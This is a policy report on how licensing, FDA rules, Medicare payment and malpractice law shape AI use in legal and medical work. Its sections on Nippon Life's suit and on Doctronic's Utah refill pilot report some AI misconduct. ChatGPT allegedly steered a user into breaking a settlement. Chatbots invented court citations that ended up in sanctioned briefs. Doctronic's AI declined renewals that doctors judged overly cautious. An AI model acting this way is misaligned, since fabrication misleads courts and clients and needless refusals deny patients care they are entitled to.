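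Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, accusing it of practicing law without a license, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and helping her abuse the court process. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

Illinois has two statutes on the unauthorized practice of law. Nippon Life relies on the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and bars any "person" from practicing law without a license. It did not use a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, although Kalish considers that law the obvious fit for a company with a chatbot.

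The choice of statute matters because the 1917 law would have avoided much of the following argument. OpenAI says that "ChatGPT is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, RTÉ reports. Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. That reply is reasonable because the law often treats companies as persons.

The two sides also disagree about intent. OpenAI says ChatGPT can't know about a settlement or intend to disrupt it. Nippon Life says the intent was OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. The timeline in the complaint is a problem for Nippon Life, because Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and first used ChatGPT for the case around January 7.

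Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the license claim focuses on the wrong question. It says the other two claims are stronger because they require only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings. That understates what Nippon Life must prove, because the complaint itself lists knowledge of the contract and intentional inducement among the requirements for interference. The article is more persuasive about OpenAI's terms of use, which have prohibited tailored legal advice since October 2025. It calls this ban a disclaimer because the ban did not change how the system works.

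The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. If the court accepts the license claim, chatbots may stop drafting court papers, just as a loss in the medical suits could stop them from giving treatment advice. If it decides that ChatGPT is only a tool that litigants use, the license requirement will do little to stop people from using AI for their own legal work. A ruling on intent alone would not settle whether the requirement applies to chatbots.

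### What keeps lawyers in the work

When a lawyer does handle a case, other rules give them reason to check the AI's output. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, whoever signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated.

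If checking the citations in a brief costs $300 and the fine for filing a false one is $10,000, skipping the check saves money only if fewer than 3% of unchecked briefs lead to a fine. The real threshold is lower, because a lawyer can also lose clients or face suspension. Sanctions therefore make checking worthwhile, but a lawyer can still let AI write the draft. Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, although a fine does little to deter someone who has no money to pay it and no license to lose.

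Malpractice law gives clients another reason to pay for a lawyer. A lawyer who misses a filing deadline is responsible even if software calculated the date. Under the professional rules in most states, a lawyer can't make clients waive malpractice claims in advance unless another lawyer advises them on the waiver. AI companies, by contrast, routinely limit their liability in their terms of use. Even so, a client who sues a lawyer over a lost case usually has to prove that a competent lawyer would have won it.

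Lawyers can also offer confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose private communications with a lawyer about legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Heppner, a former executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to prepare notes on a possible defense and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the notes because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, and the lawyers had not told Heppner to use Claude. The judge suggested that he might have ruled differently if they had.

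On that reasoning, Dela Torre may have lost the privilege for her lawyer's letter when she uploaded it. But a person without a lawyer may have some protection under a separate rule for material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also decided in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over records of AI use. Neither decision binds other courts. If most courts follow *Heppner*, people with the most to hide or lose will have a strong reason to use AI through a lawyer rather than on their own.

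### Changing the rules

Lawmakers have loosened these rules for software before. In 1999, a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to the unlicensed practice of law. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted such software, as long as it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A state that wanted to protect people's ability to do their own legal work with AI could pass a similar exemption.

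Utah went further in 2020 by opening a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program that waives some rules so that companies can test services. Participating companies may have owners who aren't lawyers, and some may provide legal help through software or unlicensed staff. The state has received few complaints of harm. But Stanford researchers counted 11 providers in the program in 2025, down from 39 in 2022, after Utah tightened the entry requirements. Most participants still used lawyers to do the legal work.

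Arizona has let people who are not lawyers own law firms since 2021. The number of such firms grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 by April 2025, according to the same researchers. An AI company can now own a law firm there and keep the profits from automating its work, while most states forbid such ownership. The firm's lawyers still need licenses, so the reform gives firms more money and more reason to use AI but does not remove the need for a lawyer.

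These results are weak evidence of what the same reforms would do today. Most of them come from years when AI could not reliably handle a legal matter, so few companies had a product that needed Utah's waiver.

England reserves less legal work for licensed professionals. Its Legal Services Act of 2007 restricts six activities, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, but not ordinary legal advice. A company there can sell AI advice on a lease without a license, though it needs authorization to run a lawsuit for a client.

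In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The firm charges £2 for a first reminder letter. Its system is not allowed to suggest case law, where the risk of made-up cases is high, and the client must approve each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work. At launch, one founder planned to check all the output and later only a sample. Few businesses would pay a solicitor's usual fee to chase a £500 invoice, so probably much of this work is new.

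### Does law or capability matter more?

Capability still limits what AI can do alone on complicated legal work. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, publishes a benchmark of multi-step legal tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that in an October 2026 test by the evaluator Vals AI, the best model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks. To fully pass a task, a model must meet every requirement, such as finding each risky clause in a contract and correcting it.

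An AI that fails this test may still have done most of the work. In an earlier evaluation on the same benchmark, the best general-purpose model met about 83% of the individual requirements. At that rate, it would meet all the requirements of a task with 14 independent ones only 7% of the time. A lawyer could save hours by starting from such a draft, but a client without legal training might not know which parts were wrong. The results therefore favor augmentation over automation, regardless of licensing. Zhang and colleagues give no score for human lawyers on the same tasks, so it is unclear how far the models are behind them.

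Few companies would have trusted AI alone with a merger or a major lawsuit in October 2026, even if states had repealed their licensing laws. For that work, the strong claim that law matters more than capability is wrong. Contracts provide weaker evidence against the claim. A company may write its own contracts without hiring an outside firm, yet the share of privately employed lawyers who work for companies outside the legal industry barely changed, from 28.7% in 2019 to 29.0% in 2024. This evidence is weaker because the figures stop before AI agents became capable, and a company's existing lawyers could have taken on more work without the company hiring others.

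In simple disputes, such as those over an unpaid invoice, AI can already draft the demand. But in most US states, a company that handled the whole claim for a customer without a lawyer would risk prosecution or a lawsuit, so customers have to manage the process themselves or pay for a lawyer. Allowing companies to sell this full service might move more of the work to AI than a better model would.

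The division between complicated and simple work may not last. The best score on Harvey's benchmark was about 7% in May 2026, so it more than tripled in five months. If models soon pass most of these tasks, the strong claim could hold for complicated work too.

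## Medicine: approval, payment and malpractice

Even if licensing law changed to let AI read scans without a doctor, a clinic would still need the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize the software for that use, health insurers to pay for the reading, and someone to cover the cost of mistakes.

In 2025, US diagnostic radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training positions, 4% more than the year before, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. Radiology had once looked likely to lose jobs early, because its images are digital and researchers can check software's answers against known diagnoses. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Training takes about five years, so the number of positions in 2025 reflects how many radiologists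 hospitals expected to need around 2030 more than what AI could do in 2025.

### The FDA's two routes

The FDA regulates most software that analyzes medical images as a medical device. Assistive software helps a doctor who still reads the scan and signs the report, for example by marking a suspicious spot or moving an urgent case up the list. Its developer generally has to show that the software performs as well as a similar product already on the market. Autonomous software gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Its developer must also show that the software will reject blurry images, images from unusual scanners and cases outside its competence, according to Works in Progress. The FDA asks for more because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

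Most developers choose the assistive route. Works in Progress counts more than 700 authorized radiology models (the FDA's list had passed 900 by mid-2025), but only a few medical AI products are allowed to work alone. A developer can't market assistive software as a replacement for the doctor, and a hospital that used it that way would struggle to defend itself if a patient were harmed.

A developer can now retrain a model without a new approval in some cases, so the article is only partly right that retraining requires one and that this keeps products behind the latest technology. Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, a developer can describe planned changes in its first application and make them later without applying again. It could retrain a model on scans from more hospitals this way, but could not turn an assistive product into an autonomous one.

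### Who signs and who gets paid

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, splits the payment for a scan. One part covers the machine and the staff who run it, and the other pays a doctor to interpret the image and write a report. Private insurers generally use the same split, so a hospital that let AI read scans alone could charge for taking them but usually not for reading them. The clinic in the earlier example was under a stricter rule and lost the whole fee.

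The rule matters less to hospitals that don't depend on fees. The Veterans Health Administration works from a budget, and Kaiser Permanente collects a fixed premium for most of its patients, so neither loses much income when a doctor stops reading a scan. If payment were the main obstacle, these systems should be the first to ask for autonomous software.

Federal rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act also require that a qualified doctor interpret every mammogram (an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer) and be named in the report. To stay qualified, the doctor must have read at least 960 mammography exams in the past two years.

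Medicare has sometimes paid extra for AI, but usually where a doctor stays involved. From late 2020, hospitals could claim up to $1,040 per patient for software from Viz.ai that spots possible strokes and alerts a specialist, who still looks at the scan.

### What malpractice policies exclude

Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts. According to Works in Progress, malpractice policies now often cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician" and exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, though the article doesn't give the number of such policies. This wording still covers a doctor who uses AI, unlike some of the AI exclusions in general business insurance, so it discourages automating diagnosis but not using AI to assist doctors.

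Many large hospital systems pay malpractice claims from their own funds up to a high limit, so the article's conclusion that hospitals can't afford to let algorithms sign reports is too strong for them. A small radiology practice can't cover claims this way, and would have to find another insurer or persuade the software company to take the risk.

### What the law doesn't explain

Even if every rule were removed, most of the radiology software described in the article could not replace a radiologist. A typical model answers one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules, while a radiologist looking for nodules would also notice a broken rib. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these products cover only a minority of the scans Americans have.

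Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when researchers test a model on scans from a new hospital. Among the models authorized in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Newer general-purpose models are less narrow and have improved quickly. On a set of 50 difficult cases published in September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 30% right, while experienced radiologists got 83%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, ahead of the trainee radiologists at 45%. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of the current gap. Even a high score on a fixed set of cases would not show how well a model performs in a busy hospital.

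A 2012 study of three hospitals found that reading images took only 36% of radiologists' time. One reader objected that the study counted meals and personal time, and that much of the remaining time went on teaching and on procedures that many radiologists don't perform. Reading images therefore probably takes a larger share of the day for the radiologists people imagine AI replacing.

Radiologists could lose jobs to AI even if reading scans is only 36% of their work. If AI did all the reading and their other duties stayed the same, a hospital system with 100 radiologists would need only 64. It would have to perform about 56% more scans to keep all 100 busy. As hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Works in Progress reports no layoffs of radiologists. But faster scanners contributed to that rise, and radiologists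 had to read every extra image. If AI did the reading, an equally large rise would be just enough to keep them all busy.

### When Medicare paid extra for software

An earlier generation of mammography software shows how strongly payment can affect use. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors using it did better than doctors alone. In 2001 Medicare began paying about $7 more for a mammogram read with the software. By 2010, doctors were using it on about 74% of US mammograms.

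One study of software that helps doctors read mammograms covered about 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors ordered 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. A later study of more than 600,000 digital mammograms found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, with or without the software. Medicare stopped paying extra for its use in 2018.

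Clinics received the extra payment for using the software, whatever it found. A clinic that read 20,000 Medicare mammograms a year could collect $140,000 more even if the software never changed a diagnosis. Adoption rates are therefore poor evidence of whether a medical tool works.

Doctors may also have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment described in Works in Progress, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without prompts found 68% on the same films. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that doctors took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. Doctors who are required to review an AI's work may therefore catch fewer of its mistakes than lawmakers expect.

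### Is regulation what protects radiologists?

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace many radiologists with AI if the rules allowed it. Radiologists replied that letting AI read images alone would harm patients. Both sides have a financial interest, since Katz's hospitals would save on salaries and the radiologists would lose work.

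Katz is right that the law completely bars AI from reading mammograms alone, because federal rules require a doctor to read them however good the software becomes. Whether the law is the main obstacle depends on how well today's AI reads mammograms without a doctor. The best evidence comes from the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, AI scored every image, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read the rest. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers than under the usual system, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common.

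These results are much better than the older software's, but they don't show that AI can work alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The Swedish saving came from dropping the second reader. American clinics normally use only one reader, so they would have to remove the only doctor to get the same saving.

Hospitals could instead let AI clear the normal mammograms and send the suspicious ones to a radiologist. Since only about five women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, this would eliminate most of the reading, but nobody would see the images in which the AI had missed a cancer. To test Katz's claim, researchers could run that system in the background while radiologists still read every mammogram, and count the cancers that only the radiologists found. If there were almost none, the federal rule would be the main thing keeping radiologists in routine screening.

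### An AI that needs no doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors recommend regular eye exams to catch the damage early. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor. A clinic employee photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

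The authorization covers only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease from diabetes, and the photographs must meet a minimum resolution. If glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the images, the software must stop and refer the patient. According to Works in Progress, its maker, Digital Diagnostics, promises to reimburse a clinic for damages caused by a wrong result, as long as the clinic followed the FDA's conditions. A clinic that tested a patient with an earlier diagnosis would lose that protection.

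Payment followed in 2021, when the American Medical Association added a billing code for automated retinal analysis. Medicare pays roughly $40 to $50 for the test. Clinics could now use an approved autonomous AI, be paid for it and be protected from liability, but few did in the first two and a half years. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, but Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for AI retinal screening in a large national database covering 2018 to mid-2023. The count includes competing products and misses some patients, and use has probably grown since then.

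Cost is a likely reason for the slow uptake of AI eye screening. Suppose a clinic spends $15,000 a year on the camera, software and staff time, and earns $45 per test. It needs about 333 tests a year to break even, and a small practice may have only 200 patients with diabetes. A hospital radiology department already owns its scanners and reads thousands of images a week, so autonomous radiology would not necessarily spread as slowly.

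Not every AI eye exam takes work from an eye doctor. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, every young diabetes patient offered an AI exam at the clinic had one, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an eye exam. Many of the AI exams would otherwise not have happened, and those that find disease send new patients to specialists.

### What Utah allows Doctronic to do

IDx-DR only detects a disease, but in Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI decides whether a patient should stay on a drug. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the prescription label or the bottle. The system checks pharmacy records for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according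 to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets three phases of review. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
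| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, and Dinsmore counts the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The state later changed the first step to be closer to Dinsmore's account. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the groups are the classes in the agreement's drug list, which has at least nine, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the whole list can move on.

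The phases largely determine whether the service can make money. If a review takes two minutes and a doctor costs $3 a minute, each review costs $6, more than the $4 the patient pays. The second phase spares the patient the wait but costs the company just as much, because a doctor still checks every renewal. The average cost of review falls only in the third phase, to between 30 and 60 cents.

### How well the system agreed with doctors

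Applied to 1,000 requests, the state's data for the first five months would work out as follows:

- The AI recommends renewing 720. The first doctor agrees with about 655 and wants more information on the other 65.
- After a second doctor looks at those 65, about 22 remain that neither doctor found appropriate to renew on the information the AI had gathered.
- The AI declines to renew 280 and passes them to a doctor. Doctors agree with about 193 of these decisions and call the other 87 overly cautious.

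The first doctor agreed with Doctronic's AI in 91% of cases, and at least one of the two doctors agreed in 97%. Nolla Health, a company in a newer Utah pilot, must reach at least 95% agreement before its AI can prescribe without advance review. Doctronic would meet that standard only if either doctor's approval were enough. Neither figure shows how often two doctors would agree about the same patient without AI, which is the natural comparison.

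Agreement also doesn't prove that the AI is safe. About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. With only 250 patients, this means the rate of serious harm is probably below about 1.2%. Doctors were also approving every prescription at the time, so the record is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

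### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Board called for the program to be suspended immediately. The board wrote that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that the board's role was advisory, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

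The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in a memo published in May. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little review of the patient's records, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Requiring full medical records would therefore hold AI to a stricter standard than people. But the office acknowledged that missing records matter most for chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's drugs treat. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, but not requiring either, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

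The board compares AI with a careful doctor, while the office compares it with a hurried one. The pilot doesn't test either comparison, because Doctronic's doctors judge the renewals on information the AI collected. A better test would randomly assign patients to the AI or the usual process, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

Such a test should also count the appointments patients skip because they no longer need one to renew a prescription. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other health problems. Doctors are paid for visits but rarely for refills, so AI renewals could reduce their income, even though many would be glad to lose the paperwork.

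In response to the criticism, the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The board also set up a working group that now reviews new proposals.

### Who pays if a renewal goes wrong

The agreement suspends licensing enforcement, but a patient harmed by a renewal can still sue. The state also promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the AI, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A doctor could therefore face a malpractice suit over a prescription they never saw, without risking their license for having trusted the AI. In its public answers, the office describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the state's promise.

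Doctronic said at the launch in January 2026 that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI, which would hold the system to the same standard as a doctor. But liability insurance pays only what the company legally owes. If a court had enforced the malpractice waiver in Doctronic's terms of service, the policy might have paid patients nothing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that its agreements forbid companies to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Companies must also either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's decisions or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects patients less, because a start-up that runs out of money can't pay them.

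### What has happened since the summer

In August 2026, seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and the state had said any extension would need a new decision. The pilot had therefore spent most of its first term testing augmentation and had not yet produced evidence on automation.

Utah expanded the program anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on October 6 that the state had approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review. One is for refills and another is for exercise plans to treat pelvic floor problems. The third, from Nolla Health, lets AI write first prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that doctors must approve Nolla's prescriptions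 for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI may issue prescriptions that a doctor checks afterward. The system can choose only from approved treatments and does not handle severe acne.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If Nolla's software counts as a medical device, it may also need the FDA's permission. The agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force. The FDA has signaled that it won't intervene in the refill pilot, but that signal is weaker than an authorization, and new leadership could take a different view.

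### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Doctors who keep the final decision must consider how a jury would judge them for following or rejecting the AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in 2021 with about 2,000 American adults, who read about a doctor choosing a drug dose that turned out to harm the patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

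Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which 1,334 adults judged cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Using AI gave the radiologist little protection when both were wrong, but it made the radiologist look much worse when the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist who expects this has good reason to follow up every alert, even though some will be false. When participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the bleed case fell from 73% to 49%.

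How the radiologist uses the AI also matters. In a follow-up experiment, about 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Reading every scan twice is safer in court but uses up the time AI was supposed to save. These percentages, like those in the earlier experiment on dividing fault, may not carry over to a real trial.

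### Should better AI mean less liability?

*Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (August 2026) finds that better AI can justify either lower or higher liability for doctors. A possible reason to lower it is that doctors have fewer AI mistakes to catch.

Suppose that checking an AI's reading takes $10 of a doctor's time and always catches an error, and that each missed error costs a patient $50,000. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 scans, a check prevents $50 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. A doctor who cares only about money will do the check if liability for a missed error exceeds $10,000.

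Now suppose the AI improves and is wrong once in 4,000 scans. A $10 check still prevents $12.50 of harm, so it is worth doing, but the doctor will skip it unless liability exceeds $40,000, a higher penalty than was needed before the AI improved. If the AI improves again and is wrong once in 10,000 scans, a check prevents only $5 of harm. The law should then stop penalizing doctors for not checking, because the check costs more than it saves.

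Courts can't easily follow such a path because they would need to know the error rate of the particular model a doctor used, which may change with every update. Malpractice law also compares doctors with their colleagues rather than with a calculated standard. During the middle stage, doctors may check too little because errors are rare. Later, they may keep checking out of habit or fear when it is no longer needed.

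### Licensing AI as a provider

Some lawmakers want to license AI itself. House Study Bill 766 in Iowa and a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, would let a state license AI as a health care provider. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved or cleared it. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

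Utah's pilots each cover one named company for a limited time, and the state can end them for any reason. A license would let a company plan years ahead, and its competitors could apply on the same terms. A license would also replace the requirement for a human with a requirement to pass a test, which better AI could meet without another change in the law.

One objection is that a company disciplined over its software might release a similar product under another name, whereas a doctor who loses a license loses their livelihood. Supporters can answer that a state could withdraw a faulty system from every patient in one day, but can't correct a bad habit shared by thousands of doctors that quickly. The state could also apply insurance and reporting duties to the company itself, so that it couldn't avoid them by renaming the product.

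Deciding what the license covers is harder. A doctor's license allows almost any kind of medicine because training and supervision by schools and hospitals limit what doctors attempt. An AI that passed a general exam might still fail at a particular task. Utah avoids this problem by approving one task and one list of drugs at a time, but AI can then take over only the tasks that someone has proposed and the state has studied.

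A state license would also leave federal rules in place. It wouldn't authorize a device that needs the FDA's permission, allow AI to sign a mammogram report, or require Medicare to pay for a reading done without a doctor. If the FDA did not object, a licensed AI could treat people who pay for themselves, as Doctronic's customers do, long before it could replace a radiologist whose hospital depends on Medicare.

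## What legal barriers mean for forecasts of AI deployment

Forecasts of which jobs AI will take over often start from exposure scores, which estimate what AI could do. Anyone who reads these scores as predictions assumes the law will allow all of it.

### What exposure scores leave out

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues set the pattern for later forecasts by asking whether AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half. In their main measure, a task counts as 1 if a language model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if it couldn't do this even with that software. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which four count as 1, four as 0.5 and two as 0, scores 0.6.

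Newer indexes are based on similar questions. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses language models as raters, and one of them judged that AI could more than halve the time pest control workers spend recording their hours. That rating would be the same whether or not the state licenses pest control workers.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures how well a job's tasks suit reinforcement learning. Railroad conductors score low on general AI exposure but high on this index, partly because a computer can check the results of their work. Yet most US freight trains must have a crew of two, so railroads could not cut the crew on those trains even if AI could do the conductor's job perfectly. The paper acknowledges that actual automation also depends on costs, wages and legal constraints, which its index does not measure.

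Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, found that legal restrictions play almost no part in the 2023 scores. They could predict with 81% accuracy whether a task was rated "no exposure" just from whether it involved the physical world, and adding legal restrictions did not improve the prediction.

### A taxonomy that includes the law

Parshall of the Canary Institute and Lopez-Luzuriaga of George Washington University rate each task separately for the reasoning it takes, the physical work it involves and the rules that restrict it. They first split O*NET's tasks into smaller activities, because a task such as "diagnose and repair heating systems" combines reasoning software could do with repairs it couldn't. This produced 23,850 items across 923 occupations.

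Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated every item. When they disagreed, the researchers gave each model all three explanations, without naming the models that wrote them, and had it rate the item again. The researchers took the majority rating and weighted the items by employment and by the time workers spend on them. The table shows the results for legal and social restrictions and the researchers' estimates of how long each kind lasts.

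| What restricts the task | Share of US working time | How long the restriction lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only customers' preference for a person | 80.4% | Months to 3 years |
| Professional standards or liability | 11.5% | 3–5 years |
| A statute | 8.0% | 5–15 years |
| The act requires a person by definition, such as sworn testimony | 0.1% | 20 years or more |

About 44.7% of working time goes to fully digital tasks that need no more than ordinary judgment, which the researchers consider within AI's reach. Excluding tasks restricted by professional standards, statutes or the need for a person lowers the figure to 40.2%, so these restrictions remove only a tenth of the work that AI could help with. Much of the other restricted work, such as nursing procedures and truck driving, is physical, so a chatbot couldn't do it anyway.

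Legal restrictions matter more as AI improves. The researchers expect that by around 2030, AI will handle expert reasoning and robots will handle objects in orderly places such as warehouses. Their figures imply that restrictions would then block about 15% of the work that AI and robots could otherwise do.

Both percentages understate the effect on automation because the taxonomy rates tasks by whether a rule stops AI from helping a licensed worker, not from replacing one. Doctors may use AI to interpret a scan, so the researchers lower that task's restriction rating, even if the law bars a clinic from letting AI read the scan alone. Their conclusion that loosening licensing laws would open up little additional work to AI may be right for augmentation, but they did not measure the effect on automation.

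Some argue that the law usually restricts only a few tasks in a licensed job. If so, AI could reduce headcount even without a change in licensing law. A nurse, for example, needs a license to give controlled drugs but not to record a patient's vital signs. Suppose restricted tasks take 20% of nurses' time and AI halves the time spent on the rest. A hospital could then provide the same care with 60% as many nurses.

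The restriction ratings are hard to validate. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga compared them with Carollo's data on which occupations the states license. Ratings of "restricted by statute" were right 88% of the time, but they identified only about half of the licensed work by one figure in the paper and 70% by another. The researchers expected some shortfall, since most tasks in a licensed job don't require the license. But the test is not independent, because they had given the models each occupation's licensing status from the same dataset.

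The models' ratings also differed on how much the law restricts. Across the same 18 occupations, the share of tasks flagged ranged from 11% to 44%, depending on the model. Once each model was given the others' explanations, the ratings were nearly the same each time the researchers repeated the process, but consistent ratings can still be wrong. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* suggests they may be too low. On the activities where its four AI raters differed most about risk, experts in management, law and related fields gave an average risk score of 2.86 out of 5, while the AI raters averaged 2.51. Those were small, older models, but a forecaster should still have a lawyer check the ratings that matter most.

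### Turning a capability date into a forecast

A taxonomy describes the barriers at one moment, whereas a forecast has to estimate when they will disappear. One way to do this has four steps:

1. Estimate when AI will do the task reliably enough to work without a person.
2. List every legal barrier that would still stop a business from using it that way.
3. Estimate each barrier's chance of removal per year.
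4. Add the chance that customers or businesses get around the barriers.

The first step needs evidence about the task itself. General measures can mislead, because a model that completes 80% of week-long software projects may have a quite different success rate on medical images.

For the third step, suppose a barrier has the same chance of removal, p, every year. The chance that it survives t years is (1 − p)^t, and the median wait is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). The median wait is about 6.6 years if p is 10% and about 2.4 years if p is 25%.

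A forecaster could start from how often similar rules have changed. If two of 50 states drop a rule in a year, the starting estimate is a 4% yearly chance, which implies a median wait of 17 years in a typical state. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give 5–15 years for statutes. If that range is for the median, the yearly chance is between 4.5% and 13%. They offer no data for the range, so it is an informed guess.

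Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether US hospitals will be free to let AI read routine chest X-rays without a doctor within four years. Three barriers prevent this: the FDA has not authorized the software for that use, state law requires a doctor to read them, and insurers pay only for a doctor's reading. Each barrier has a 25% chance of being removed per year (the numbers are invented).

One such barrier has a 68% chance of being gone within four years. If three such barriers are independent, the chance that all are gone by then is about 31%. The median wait for all three is about 5.5 years, more than twice the wait for one. A forecaster who considers only the most obvious barrier will therefore expect change too soon.

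### Why barriers tend to fall together

Real barriers are rarely independent. A single statute could license an AI system, require insurers to pay for its work and set liability rules for it. A crisis can also lower several barriers at once. In the spring of 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Medicare began paying for many more video appointments while states relaxed the rules on treating patients across state lines.

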